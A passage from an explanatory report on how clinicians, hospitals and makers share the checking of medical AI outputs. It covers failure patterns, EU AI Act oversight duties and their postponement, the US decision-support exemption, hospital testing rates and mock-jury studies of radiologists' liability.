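| Pneumothorax AI, no chest drain | Look for the lung's edge even after a negative output | Score of 0.77 instead of 0.94 |
| AI-written X-ray report | Compare the side and each negative statement with the image | One radiologist's audit of 100 reports |
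| Medication AI, two strengths of one medicine | Add up the intended dose before stopping either | One clinician's audit of 277 patients |
| Medication AI, frail or dying patient | Ask whether the guideline fits the patient's goals | The same audit |

A warning like this is useful only if clinicians can recognize the situation it describes. They can see a chest drain or a deformed bone, but not a subtle difference in how a scanner processed an image, so software would have to detect that. Clinicians may also not read a long list of warnings.

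A failure pattern rarely justifies reversing the output. Suppose the hip-fracture AI were wrong about half of the deformed hips that are broken and half of those that are intact. Its output would then carry no information about deformed hips. A patient with a 14% risk of a fracture would still have that risk after either output, and the clinician would have to decide without the AI's help. With a milder pattern, in which the AI is wrong 20% of the time, most outputs are still right. But the break-even rate is several times higher than for an AI that is 95% accurate, so the clinician can reasonably overrule it more often.

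An update may remove one failure pattern and introduce another, so Amoei and colleagues would repeat their audit after every significant new version. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that began writing a separate monitoring plan for each of its own algorithms in 2024. The department tracks each algorithm's performance and uses the results to revise its estimates of how likely each hazard is and how well the safeguards work.

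## Who should do the checking: the clinician, the hospital or the maker

Writers on medical AI disagree about how much of the checking should fall to the doctor and how much to the hospital or the system's maker. A radiology department that writes a monitoring plan for each algorithm has staff who can track its errors for years. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes has no such staff, but is usually held responsible for the decision.

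One reason for the clinician to do the checking is that only someone at the bedside can see that a patient with a normal lactate result has cold hands and is breathing fast. Another is that the clinician, as the licensed professional who signs the order, is accountable for it. Abdelqader and colleagues conclude that nobody can delegate accountability to an algorithm. They give clinicians seven questions to ask about any tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients and what happens when it is wrong.

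The same paper contains much of the argument against leaving the checking to clinicians. Hospitals rarely consult clinicians before buying a tool, and few clinicians have seen its validation data. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and hospitals point to the vendors' certificates. Clinicians are accountable whether they follow the AI or override it, though they can see little of how it works. Abdelqader and colleagues would avoid tools that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control, unless the tools have formal evidence and governance. Telling doctors to review every output may shift the blame for errors to them without making errors less likely.

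These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different checks.

### Matching the checks to people

A single clinician sees too few patients to detect most of an AI's weaknesses. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and an AI detects 80% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients and 92.5% of cases in everyone else. A doctor who uses the AI on 2,000 patients a year will see about 10 ill people from that group. The AI will miss two of them on average, instead of about one at the higher sensitivity, and no doctor could notice that difference. A hospital with 100,000 similar patients would have about 500 ill people in the group, and the AI would miss about 100 of them instead of about 38. The hospital could detect that difference if it found out which patients were ill.

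Abdelqader and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that hundreds of US hospitals used. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. A nurse on the ward would soon notice the false alarms, but the missed patients are harder to notice because no alert connects them with the AI.

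The table matches each check with the people who have the data, time and skill for it.

| Check | Who is best placed to do it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's data | The treating clinician or nurse | Software that lists the inputs and when staff recorded them |
| A colleague's opinion | The clinician in doubtful cases, the hospital for routine second readings | Time in colleagues' schedules |
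| Bias in the training data | The maker and outside researchers | Results for each patient group from hospitals |
| The threshold | The hospital | Clinicians' views on which errors do the most harm |
| Accuracy on local patients | The hospital | Confirmed diagnoses and reports of errors |
| Error analysis | The maker, or several hospitals together | Wrong outputs and the patients' outcomes |

Makers have the training data, but they also have a product to sell, so checks by outside researchers such as Obermeyer and colleagues are also important. Error analysis may need more cases than one hospital has, as with the rare bone deformities in the hip-fracture audit.

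This leaves the clinician with the jobs nobody else can do in time: making sure the data are right, recognizing when a known failure pattern applies to the patient, and asking for help when something doesn't fit. But a clinician can't recognize a failure pattern that the hospital or the maker never looked for.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to makers, which it calls providers, and to organizations that use AI, which it calls deployers. A hospital is a deployer, and a doctor who runs a private practice may be one too.

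According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must supply high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's aim for this oversight, which is to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after makers have met other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight by clinicians is therefore supposed to supplement testing rather than replace it.

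The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor with three minutes per case might be competent but still lack the support. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose, which should rule out running children's X-rays through an AI meant for adults.

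*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A maker can warn radiologists about over-reliance but can't shorten their worklists. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need an outside assessment before sale, which include many medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by the time of that update. In the meantime,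 makers still have to follow medical device law, which, as Parchmann and colleagues note, requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale.

Even then, the new duties generally won't apply to any copy of a system, including copies sold later, if the maker sold the first one before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change the design. A private hospital could buy a chest X-ray AI in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 because another hospital bought the same model in 2027. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

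The 2026 regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the makers' duties, including those in Article 14, where medical device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. This power doesn't cover Article 26, so the hospital's duties should stay the same even if the maker's are reduced.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to medical devices. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If the EU did the same with medical devices, equivalent duties would have to come from medical device law.

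Two relevant provisions already apply. Under the first, hospitals and makers must support their staff in learning about AI, though they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Under the second, hospitals may use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions on security and deletion. Under the regulation, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

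### The American test of independent review

US law relies more on the clinician's own review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations, and it can't analyse medical images. Bob's X-ray system would therefore count as a device however well it explained its labels, but a program that recommended an antibiotic based on a patient's record might not.

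The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it draws on and how well it performed in clinical studies. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

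For exempt software, the doctor's review partly takes the place of the FDA's, so the exemption makes most sense when a recommendation is easy to verify, such as a drug dose with a cited guideline. If the software combines 40 test results into a risk score, the doctor can read the results and a description of the method and still not know whether the score is right. The experiments on explanations give little reason to think that reading more about the model would help.

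The rules therefore assume quite different checks.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Check it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Maker | A person who knows the system's limits watches for anomalies |
| EU, Article 26, on oversight | Hospital | A trained person with enough authority and support acts on doubts |
| EU, Article 26, on input data | Hospital, where it controls the data | Someone makes sure the data suit the system |
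| EU, Article 26, on monitoring | Hospital | Someone follows the system's performance over time |
| US test of independent review | Maker, if it wants the exemption | A clinician examines the basis for one recommendation |

The expiring US requirement for model cards assumed that someone would also review the training data.

### Whether hospitals can do their share

Making hospitals responsible for local testing helps only if they do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. More hospitals may run these tests now. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports and didn't measure how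 good the tests were.

Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Most hospitals that used models got them from the company that supplied their record software. So a small independent hospital may run the same model as a large one without knowing how well the model works on its own patients. Its clinicians have the least information to help them check outputs, even though they most need to do so themselves.

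Hospitals also need to repeat these tests, but Abdelqader and colleagues state that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated, partly because hospitals rarely have funding for it and regulators require it even less often.

### What patients and clinicians expect

For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (2026), Rainey, McFadden and Gill interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where hospitals hadn't yet adopted AI for diagnosing lung cancer. Both groups wanted a person to make the final decision and to oversee the AI's continuing quality checks. One member of the public compared a clinician's use of AI to consulting a colleague, and was happy with it as long as someone qualified did the final review.

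The public trusted clinicians to choose and use the tools well. The clinicians knew they would make the final decision, but some had little knowledge to base it on. One experienced nurse had never worked with AI, and another said she would need to know how effective a tool was before she could commit to its answer. A medical physicist pointed out that specialists in Northern Ireland and France would outline the same structure on a scan differently, so it matters whose outlines a model learned from.

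A retired doctor, a nurse or an oncologist can't produce this information alone. Patients in this study trusted that clinicians had checked the AI, and clinicians wanted evidence that a hospital or maker would have to supply. One member of the public assumed, without being sure, that an AI is tested much like a new drug before hospitals use it. That assumption would be wrong for some decision-support software in the United States.

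Interviewees also expected AI to be highly accurate. Another thought people should know, for instance, that an AI had read 10,000 MRI scans without a mistake, or was right 99.999% of the time. The 13 participants had volunteered after answering an earlier survey, so their views may not be typical. But patients who expect near-perfect AI may harshly judge a doctor who overrules it.

### The mock-jury study

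Researchers from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall tested how people judge such a doctor. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about an invented lawsuit. A 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms had a CT scan to look for bleeding in the brain. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

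Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI's output and then with it. Everything else was the same, including the missed bleed. Among those told about one reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told about two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

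Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the paper appeared in *Nature Health* on March 10, 2026. It says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the paper's figures show an increase of about 41%.

The team had used the same case in an earlier experiment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports what happened when the AI missed the bleed too. Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative outputs that are wrong.

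| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |
| AI and radiologist both missed the bleed | About half |
| Both missed the bleed, and jurors knew the AI's false omission rate | About a third |

Reading the scan twice reduced the blame to about the level seen when the AI also missed the bleed, though the figures come from separate experiments. The researchers didn't investigate why. Participants may have seen two readings as more careful or valued an opinion formed without the AI. The study can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who first read the scan without the AI also read it more times.

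Real cases could turn out differently, because the participants read a summary and gave their own verdicts, while a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. The participants also judged only the radiologist, and might have divided the blame if the patient had sued the hospital or the AI's maker too. In some countries, court-appointed experts decide liability instead of lay jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether the American pattern extends to those countries, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

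### The incentives for doctors and hospitals

If courts behave like these mock jurors, a radiologist has a personal reason to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing are too severe, and that patients then suffer anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests. The harm could be worse for a suspected stroke. If the AI wrongly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees to be safe, a patient who needed t-PA may not get it.

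In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that false alarms from their brain-bleed detection tool were infrequent enough to be acceptable. About a third thought the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits.

Reading every scan twice is a better way for radiologists to protect themselves, because it also gives them an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. But it takes longer, and the situation in the lawsuit is rare. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations. The first reader missed 24 bleeds that at least one of the three AIs found, or about one per 163 examinations. A second reader found 16 of the 24, so a radiologist who looked again after a flag would probably find many of them. Missing a bleed after the AI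 had flagged it, as in the lawsuit, should be even rarer.

Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower liability. A practice might be tempted to get the same protection by rushing the first reading. The mock jurors knew that the radiologist had read the scan twice but not how carefully, so a five-second glance before opening the AI's output might have impressed them just as much, even though it would add very little as a check.

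Knowing the AI's error rate affects how people judge radiologists, and this gives hospitals a more useful incentive, which is to test the AI locally. Bernstein adds that people who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI, perhaps because people otherwise overestimate how accurate AI is. The maker's figure for the false omission rate may not hold for a hospital's own patients, so local testing can give clinicians a number that helps them judge negative outputs and may also help to defend them in court.

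Hospitals could also have a reason not to measure an AI's error rate: one that found a high rate and kept using the AI unchanged might seem more at fault than one that had never checked. Records may also be missing by the time they are needed, because malpractice cases can take years and the European rules will require hospitals to keep an AI's logs for only six months. A hospital would have to keep its records for much longer to show what the AI's output was and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing it.
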